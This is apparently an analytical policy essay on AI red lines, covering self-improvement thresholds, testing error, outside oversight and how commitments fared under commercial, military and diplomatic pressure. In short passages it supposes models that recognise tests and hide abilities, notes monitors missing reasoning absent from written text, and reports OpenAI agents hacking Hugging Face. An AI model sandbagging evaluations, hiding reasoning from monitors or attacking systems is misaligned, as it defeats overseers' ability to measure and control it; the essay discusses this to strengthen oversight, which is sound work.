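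Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a tester can calculate in an afternoon. But it depends on the text and on how the model divides text into pieces, so developers would have to standardise both. Testers also learn little from it about skills that a model gains from later training or from tools. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to run experiments, which illustrates the forecaster's complaint.

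The complaint is correct, but it applies to most rules. A speed limit also punishes some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, and it still saves lives. Regulators could reduce the problem by using several indicators, because a model that looks weak on one may look strong on another. They could also write the harm into law and let technical experts update the indicators. But developers would then be less sure what the rule will require next year, and would have a reason to lobby the experts.

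### From a capability to a risk

Similar problems affect red lines on weapons and hacking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that current thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. For example, "meaningful uplift" identifies a real concern about biological weapons, but two regulators could disagree about whether the same model provides it.

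California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines the harm more precisely. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But nobody can use a test result to predict how many people will die, because benchmarks show that a capability exists, while the harm also depends on who wants to use it and how well their targets defend themselves.

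Risk modelers try to fill this gap by breaking an attack into steps and estimating the chance of success at each one. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of success at each. The whole attack succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If an AI model raises the chance at each step to 70 percent, the whole attack succeeds about 24 percent of the time. A government could set a limit on the increase in the whole attack's chance of success instead of on a test score.

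These figures assume that the steps are independent. If success at all four depends on the same skill, an attacker who gets through the first will get through the rest, and the overall chance of success is 70 percent. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models assume independence, an assumption that is rarely justifiable. It also gets harder to check as a model gains variables, because ten variables have 45 pairs that might be related.

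The estimates for recursive self-improvement would be even less reliable. Hacking has a long record of past attacks, but nobody has observed an AI system improving itself beyond human control, so there is no data on how often that leads to harm. For now, a limit on self-improvement will therefore probably have to be based on capabilities, despite the weaknesses of that approach.

### Where developers draw the line

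Starting from companies' own limits has a precedent. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison, lists twelve developers that had published such a framework. But the three leading American developers measure self-improvement in different ways.

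OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels of AI capability. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that AI makes progress from one generation of models to the next five times faster for several months.

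Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for AI research. In the September 2025 version, one of these was the ability to do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

Governments can't set a common threshold by choosing the strictest of these, because they measure different things. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds measure research speed, while Google's concerns whether AI can replace people. A company could speed up its research fivefold and still rely on a few indispensable scientists, or it could replace a whole team but progress no faster because it lacked chips.

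A year's progress takes six months at twice the usual speed, but only about ten weeks at five times. The blog post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's threshold was met. This is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the usual speed produce 35 months of progress. OpenAI's framework also lists an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but that would be at least as hard to measure.

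The post also criticizes OpenAI for never defining "generational improvement" or "several months". Anthropic's wording was simpler but still confused people, because it could mean doubling the overall rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified it in a later version. Doubling productivity may not double the rate of progress, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

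On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed shared standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Checking those limits would require another indicator, one that compares AI with humans rather than with last year's AI.

### Why a known line helps

Developers and governments could argue about the right level for years. But Scott Barrett, the economist who classified global public goods, and his colleague Astrid Dannenberg have found good evidence that people cooperate much better when they know exactly where a danger begins.

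In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15. The group could avoid this loss if each student spent €6 on 15 chips. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

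When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, a single person bought far fewer chips than promised. All ten groups avoided the loss in another version, where the students still knew the required number but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

Cooperation collapsed when the required number was uncertain. In this version, a computerised wheel picked a number between 100 and 200 after the students had bought their chips. They proposed higher targets than before, 166 chips on average, but bought only 77. Nine of the ten groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance.

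*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much uncertainty a group can cope with. Its results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 results, so both sets probably come from the same groups.

| Chips the group needed | Groups (out of 10) certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
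|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0, though 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

The sudden change between the second and third rows follows from the prices. An expensive chip costs €1 and pays its buyer back €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. If the required number could be anywhere in a range of ten, and the others have bought enough chips to bring the group into that range, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points. That is worth €1.50, so a selfish player should buy it. In a range of 20, the same chip is worth €0.75, which is less than its net cost. The two are equal at a range of about 15.8, which is 15 divided by 0.95.

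Nobody knows at what point self-improvement becomes dangerous, and experts don't agree on a range, so AI resembles the bottom row of the table at best. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and finds that an uncertain threshold is still better for cooperation than no threshold.

Governments could only partly solve the problem by announcing an exact line. In the experiments, a group that fell one chip short of a known threshold was certain to lose money, so nobody had to enforce the threshold. A developer that goes slightly over a legal limit is not certain to suffer harm, because the real danger may lie well above or below the limit, so people would have to punish violations. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion for the climate and recommend trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty. An exact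 line would make such penalties easier to apply, since treaty members could at least agree on who had crossed it.

The students succeeded when the size of the loss was uncertain, which is more encouraging. Governments may not have to agree on how bad a loss of control would be, as long as they all think it is worth avoiding.

The comparison is limited because the players were students who played once for small sums, while governments negotiate for years and can punish each other. The players' chips also counted toward a shared total, whereas a limit on AI self-improvement fails if even one party breaks it. The two groups that failed because of one person are therefore probably a better guide to AI than the eight that succeeded.

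### When the test is wrong

Even a perfectly clear red line needs a test to identify the models that cross it, and tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models cross the line, and a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will catch 18 of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 harmless ones, so almost three in four of the 67 models it flags will be harmless.

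So one positive result is a poor reason to shut a model down permanently. A second, equally accurate test of the 67 flagged models would again flag about 16 of the dangerous ones and only two or three of the harmless ones. But the regulator would then miss about four dangerous models instead of two.

If missing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly flagging a safe one, the regulator can run both tests on all 1,000 models and act on any positive result. This would give it about an 82 percent chance of catching all 20 dangerous models, but it would also wrongly flag about 96 safe ones. Testing fewer models is often better. If the regulator could use computing power or earlier scores to narrow the field to 40 models, including all 20 dangerous ones, the original test would wrongly flag only about one.

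These calculations assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. That is doubtful for AI, since a model that recognises one test and hides its abilities may well do the same on the next. The experts whom Jackson and colleagues convened raised this concern, and also worried that developers might game the tests or report results selectively. A second test should therefore use a different method from the first, such as observing how the model performs in real research instead of setting it more problems.

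A safety margin can allow for measurement errors and testing delays. The blog post on OpenAI's red line proposes a halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, or roughly 340 working hours. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and a thorough assessment takes two. The best model's horizon could then grow by about 41 percent during the assessment, so testing would have to start when the horizon reached 240 hours. If the test might also understate the horizon by half, the limit would have to be a measured 120 hours, or three weeks of work.

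That large margin would hold back some models that were far from dangerous. Developers would have good reason to want better tests, because each improvement in accuracy would let the regulator safely raise the limit.

### What outsiders can see

At present, developers mostly judge themselves. According to the same blog post, self-improvement was the only risk category in the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had tested. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability. Anthropic's policy sets out how the company will choose external reviewers for its risk reports and what access they will get, but a company that picks its own reviewers can avoid those most likely to find fault.

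The signatories of the September statement want auditors, not companies, to decide what to test and to publish what they find. They cite a letter, signed by more than 200 experts, on the minimum conditions for placing evaluators inside AI companies.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | What a model does under test | Models that the company never releases, and abilities that a model hides |
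| Auditors inside the company | How staff use AI in research | Work that the company keeps from them |
| Logs from data centres and cloud providers | How much computing power a customer used, and when | What the chips were computing |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Plans that appear in the text | Reasoning that doesn't appear there |
| Cryptographic commitments | Whether a company has changed a record | Whether the record was true in the first place |

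Internal use is the most serious gap in a limit on self-improvement. A model can do AI research inside a company for months without any customer seeing it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Testing products just before launch would be too late. The September statement therefore asks developers to demonstrate safety for internal deployment too.

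OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes some controls on internal use, including sealed test environments during research and close monitoring once staff start using a model. These are sensible precautions, but an outsider can't tell from a company's own description how well they work.

Computing power is easier to observe. Participants in London suggested that providers keep logs of large AI workloads and disclose them to regulators. The logs would reveal a huge training run but be much less useful for spotting self-improvement, since a thousand AI agents doing research may look much like a thousand doing office work for customers.

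More efficient methods also weaken any limit based on computing power. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year, a limit that catches that capability today will be eight times too high in three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time it would apply to more companies.

Before training, a developer can make a cryptographic commitment by publishing a short code calculated from its plans or records, which stay private. If the developer rewrites them after something goes wrong, an auditor can tell because the new version produces a different code. This doesn't help if the developer lied in the original version, or ran a second project and kept no records of it.

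Some gaps are political. Participants in London expected governments and companies to cite national security as a reason to accept only superficial oversight, and auditors can't check a military laboratory if they are denied access.

### What should follow a breach

The September statement calls for "appropriate shutdown mechanisms" but doesn't specify what a company must do once a model crosses the line. OpenAI's experience with its hacking threshold shows why a rule needs to state this in advance.

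According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without help, or carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if a model reached that level until it had specified good enough safeguards.

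After the agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some safety experts argued that OpenAI might already have crossed its own line. That depends on how one interprets words such as "many", "well-defended" and "new". One or two hacked companies are probably not "many", but the attack might have been new enough to meet the other condition.

OpenAI used the Critical label for a different model, Astra. By mid-August it had announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Acting on "can't rule out" was a good decision, because it put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. But OpenAI wrote the definition, judged the evidence and chose the safeguards. By then it was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules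 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

A rule on self-improvement could set out two responses to test results and leave the judgement to an independent authority. If a first test flagged a model, the developer could keep selling it but would need a person to approve each AI research project the model worked on. If a different test confirmed the result, the developer would have to stop using the model for AI research until the authority accepted evidence that such use was safe. A false alarm would then slow a developer's research for some weeks, and the 49 harmless models in the example above could stay on the market.

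### Would enforcement need intrusive surveillance?

Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that enforcing a red line on self-improvement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. One frontier researcher said verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Software is easy to copy and hide, and almost any programmer can try to improve an AI system. To be certain that nobody crossed the line, a government might have to monitor everyone's computer.

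For now, enforcing a limit would not require monitoring everyone. Only about a dozen companies are at or near the frontier, and they need enormous data centres. Inspectors could monitor those buildings, much as chemical weapons inspectors visit factories but not homes. Governments also don't have to catch every amateur, because an amateur with a few chips is very unlikely to start a dangerous cycle of AI self-improvement before a frontier laboratory does.

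Inspectors can also collect less information. A data centre could report how much computing power each large customer used without revealing what the customer typed. Auditors could read sensitive records on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions. Simple rules make this easier, since an inspector needs to see less to check one number than to judge a whole research programme. A former frontier researcher described red lines as the least intelligent form of supervision possible but the most trustworthy.

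Critics of red lines often prefer transparency. Almost all of the 25 researchers supported some form of it, and five clearly favoured it over rigid thresholds. Developers would have to report how much of their research AI was doing, and governments could respond as the evidence came in. This avoids setting a threshold that looks wrong two years later, and the reports would help regulators choose a better one. But transparency doesn't oblige anyone to stop, and it doesn't remove the problem of surveillance, because somebody still has to check that the reports are true.

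The objection will get stronger with time. If the computing power that a dangerous system needs halves every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to monitor universities, small companies and perhaps some private homes, and a government with that much access could easily abuse it. So a limit on self-improvement is easiest to defend as a way to gain time while few organizations can cross it, which is roughly what the September statement calls for.

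## What happens to red lines under commercial, military and diplomatic pressure?

Even a limit that outsiders can check does little good if the people who set it drop it under pressure. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Two days later it refused to lift two limits on how the American military could use Claude, although the government was threatening to punish it. Later that year the EU decided how much of its AI Act to keep on schedule, and diplomats in Geneva tried to agree on rules for weapons that choose their own targets.

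### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Anthropic ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it would buy only from AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models.

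In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) defended the two limits on different grounds. On surveillance, he argued that the law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a contract permitting any lawful use would allow this. On weapons, his main objection was that today's models are too unreliable. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the department improve them, but it didn't accept the offer.

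Only the surveillance limit is a red line in the strict sense. The weapons limit is closer to a threshold, because Anthropic might lift it once the technology and oversight were good enough. Both limits are also narrower than they sound. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so its surveillance limit does not protect Mexicans or Germans, who may dislike surveillance as much as Americans do.

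A senior official told Axios that the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand", Scientific American reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday, 27 February, to provide full access, according to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*. The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Amodei said the government had never done to an American company. It also threatened to force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, which DW called Cold War-era legislation. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since they treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

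Anthropic refused. On the Friday, President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the formal letter arrived on 4 March and covered only work on the department's own contracts, so most customers could carry on. He also promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the military switched to something else.

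OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day the government cut off Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Much of that protection relied on existing law and the department's own policies, so it would be weak if Amodei is right that the law allows too much. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording against deliberately using OpenAI's models to spy on Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the lawful-use standard.

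Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their companies to refuse the same two uses. They argued that the department was setting the companies against each other by making each afraid that another would give in. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but here the customer benefits from it. OpenAI signed with the department despite the letter.

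Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate laws to label it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

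Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

Anthropic kept both limits and lost its largest military customer. It could afford the loss. In February it had said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, 70 times the value of the contract. But the military can buy from OpenAI and xAI instead, so Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented any of the uses it objected to.

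### Should a vendor set such limits?

Many people think elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide what the military may do with AI. According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Hegseth's central point is that the Pentagon needn't rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can tighten surveillance laws, but nobody elected Amodei. A company with different values might refuse to help defend an ally. If every supplier wrote its own rules, officers would have to remember in a crisis which model refuses which task. Unlike a rifle maker, an AI company can also change its product after delivery, which worried Katsas.

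Amodei concedes much of this. He says the military makes military decisions and that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation. The argument is convincing about those decisions and about any secret change to a model that soldiers depend on.

The argument is much weaker against limits that a company states openly in a contract. The Pentagon could have read the two exclusions, decided it couldn't work with them and bought from someone else. Amodei accepted that it had every right to do so. Labelling the company a security risk goes further, because other suppliers can see what may happen to them if they refuse. Elected government also includes Congress, which could pass a law to settle the question of purchased data.

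Still, a vendor's limit is a poor substitute for that law. It applies only to that vendor's products, and the vendor can withdraw it at will, as Anthropic had just done with a different limit.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The last version before the change, from May 2025, was more specific. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger protection against theft, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training" until the protection was in place. If it couldn't secure an existing model by any quicker means, it would delete the weights.

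Under an exception in a footnote to the same version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby the US government to act. The exception was already broader than in the 2023 version, which, according to GovAI, had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".

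The version of February 2026 turned the exception into the normal case:

| Situation | Old policy (May 2025) | New policy (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready | Pause training of comparable or stronger models | No general duty to pause |
| A rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, if it admits the risk and lobbies for regulation | Anthropic recommends strong safeguards for the whole industry but doesn't commit to them alone |
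| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Same duty to pause | Delay until there is a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Same duty to pause | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are as good |

The last two duties will rarely apply, though they sound substantial. Developers seldom know enough about each other to meet the conditions. One duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and the other only if it has strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor that has such a model or soon will.

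Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions is competition with other developers. If it stopped development while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would no longer be able to do useful safety research. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

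Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to use than expected. By 2025 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and it switched on stronger safeguards that May. But a long laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high either. The company concluded that this uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some safeguards it might need later were also beyond any single company. It cites a RAND report that called the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

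Another reason for the rewrite was that the prospect of a long pause had begun to distort how Anthropic assessed risk, according to Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). A company that must stop when it declares a model dangerous has a strong incentive to find that the model isn't dangerous. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and that meeting the matching requirements might have meant pausing for years. He also says he never expected the policy to bring about a substantial voluntary pause. He wanted it to push companies to build safeguards faster, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

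Critics reply that Anthropic had let people believe something else. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Another objects that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. A third says people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Some commenters also complain that the people weakening the policy stand to become very rich when Anthropic goes public.

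Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now place no value on any laboratory's safety commitments. In the LessWrong copy of the post, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says he never had any faith in the policy and asks others to take note, and a reader asks where he had said so beforehand.

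The two GovAI researchers who reviewed the change disliked it at first but then changed their minds. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new risk reports, which Anthropic has promised to publish every three to six months.

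GovAI is probably right that honesty is an improvement, but the critics have the stronger argument about the original promise. Competition between laboratories was already well known in 2023, and Karnofsky himself says the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery. But the thresholds were now getting close. Anthropic acknowledges that no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, so it gave up the commitment before anyone had tested it. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, a freedom every company has.

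### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. All 128 members have to agree before they can adopt anything. In 2019 they endorsed non-binding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they never agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

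Agreement is possible under the consensus rule. In 1995 the same forum banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made much use of them. The ban was narrow enough to allow range-finders and other military lasers, and few generals thought they needed blinding lasers. Autonomous drones are much harder to give up, because armies in Ukraine and elsewhere already find them useful.

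In autumn 2026 supporters of a treaty tried again, and their proposal shrank as the deadline approached. Løvold (2026) describes the first two steps in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. In early October seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the mandate, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution on the subject, but a large majority has little power under a consensus rule.

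The members met in Geneva from 16 November and finished after four in the morning on the 21st. They agreed to hold further discussions and develop rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while big arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent hours on a few words. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

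Supporters of binding rules think technology will overtake diplomacy, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. The United States has long argued that the laws of war already apply to these weapons, and that more precise machines could spare civilians. The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

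The supporters gave up the treaty mandate to keep Russia and the United States in the talks, but the deal does not rule out a treaty. Two days earlier, Trump and Xi had reportedly agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. The American government will apparently accept a loose principle but not yet a binding rule.

A binding text would apply only to states that ratified it, so the United States and Russia could stay out. They may still oppose one because a treaty can change how states outside it behave. After landmine talks under this convention produced weak rules in 1996, a group of states agreed a separate treaty the following year that banned anti-personnel mines completely. The United States never joined that treaty, but it restricted its own use of the mines for long periods. Some observers and former officers now recommend a separate process for autonomous weapons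 too.

The mine ban also shows that such rules may not last. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland accepted the ban when they felt safe, but left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian invasion. Although the treaty was legally binding, it allowed members to leave after six months' notice.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright and regulates a much longer list of "high-risk" uses. These include software that screens job applicants, decides who gets a loan or helps the police assess evidence. Developers of such systems have to manage their risks, document how they work and make sure a person can oversee them. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Those for AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, were due a year later.

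In November 2025 the European Commission used the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws, to propose a delay. Its best argument was that the standards bodies were late with the technical standards, so companies would have had to guess how to comply. It also argued that a delay would help competitiveness. Dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause that summer, and the American government also disliked the EU's digital rules. Civil society groups answered that the delay rewarded companies for not preparing and left people unprotected from systems that were already making decisions about them.

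The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the two starting dates by 16 months and a year, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The same law also bans AI "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, and AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. The European Commission hadn't proposed this ban. Legislators added it after users of X got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and in some cases children in pictures, which caused outrage in many countries. The Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives 2 December as the start of the ban, which left companies about four months to prepare.

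Supporters of the ban on nudification apps probably didn't have to accept the delay in exchange for it, because hardly anyone in European politics wanted to defend the apps. The EU also left its older prohibitions, such as the one on social scoring, in place.

The two decisions suggest that victims get more attention when they can tell what was done to them. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online knows what happened and can describe it to a journalist. An applicant whom a biased program rejects usually gets a polite email and may not know about the bias. Such a rejection can ruin someone's career but rarely causes a scandal, even though it may happen to many more people.

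### Which lines held?

The four cases contain five limits, because the EU treated two of its own very differently.

| Limit | Narrow? | Legally binding? | Shared by competitors? | Public revulsion? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two military limits | Yes | Only as contract terms | Partly | Some | Kept, at the cost of government business |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | No | No | No | No | Dropped |
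| Ban on autonomous weapons | Depends on the wording | No | Not by the main arms producers | Yes, in many countries | Not yet agreed |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | No | Yes | Yes, by everyone selling in the EU | No | Postponed |
| EU ban on nudification apps and abuse material | Yes | Yes | Yes, by everyone selling in the EU | Yes | Adopted |

Narrowness is the explanation that best fits which red lines have lasted. Anthropic could exclude two military uses and still offer the Pentagon everything else, whereas a pause would have held up the products its whole business depends on. The EU's new ban affects a few disreputable apps and some image generators, while the high-risk duties affect thousands of ordinary companies. But narrow limits may last mainly because keeping them requires little sacrifice. If so, limits on frontier development are less likely to last, because a rule strict enough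 to matter would require the leading companies to sacrifice a great deal.

A law gives opponents of a retreat time to object, even when they lose. Legal force didn't prevent the retreat from the high-risk duties, but it made the process slower and more public, because the Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, which took eight months. Five countries left the mine ban legally, but they had to announce it and wait. Anthropic, by contrast, needed only its own board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company.

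Companies most need competitors to share a limit when they would fall behind by keeping it on their own. Anthropic's whole case against pausing was that it would fall behind if it paused alone, which is a reasonable argument. It kept its military limits without much help from competitors, but those limits would do more good if every supplier had them. The EU's high-risk duties applied to everyone who sells there, but European companies still complained about rivals elsewhere who didn't have to comply.

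Public revulsion probably explains why the EU could ban nudification apps so quickly, since voters can punish a European legislator who defends them. The pope, the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general have all called for binding rules on autonomous weapons, but revulsion has achieved less in Geneva, where voters have little hold over a Russian diplomat.

These explanations could easily be wrong. The comparison here leaves out autonomous weapons, where there is no agreed limit to keep, and counts "partly", "some" and "only as contract terms" as "no". Of the remaining four limits, the two narrow ones held and the two broad ones didn't. If each limit had an even chance of holding, whatever its features, that exact result would happen by luck one time in 16. But any of the four features could have appeared to explain which limits held. Two of them, legal force and sharing, apply to the same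 two limits, so the four features give three distinct patterns, and the chance of matching one of them by luck is 3 in 16, or almost one in five.

The four cases are also a poor sample. Two come from one company, and all four made the news because they were disputed. No major developer openly sells help with nerve gas, but that limit goes unreported because nobody publicly asks for an exception. Anthropic has kept its military limits since the government cut it off, but that was less than a year ago. The EU's new ban has applied for only a few days, and it won't face much pressure until the Commission has to decide whether to fine a large company for breaking it.

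## Can a broad coalition be built without trading away its red lines?

More countries usually join a prohibition if it requires less of them. In the autonomous weapons talks, where every member has a veto, supporters of a treaty kept Russia and the United States involved by giving up the promise of one. If a larger membership always weakens the rules, anyone who wants firm red lines has to accept a small coalition.

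### Do more members mean weaker duties?

Governments obey most of the treaties they sign, even though few treaties punish violators. In the 1990s some scholars concluded that persuasion and technical help matter more than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments also choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring district because they now play easier music. She doesn't notice the change in music and decides that rehearsals are useless.

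Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two states with high tariffs, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if each side punishes cheating for two rounds. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was shallow in this sense, because it let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Likewise, perfect compliance with the Paris Call would be hard to interpret, because some signatories already test their models.

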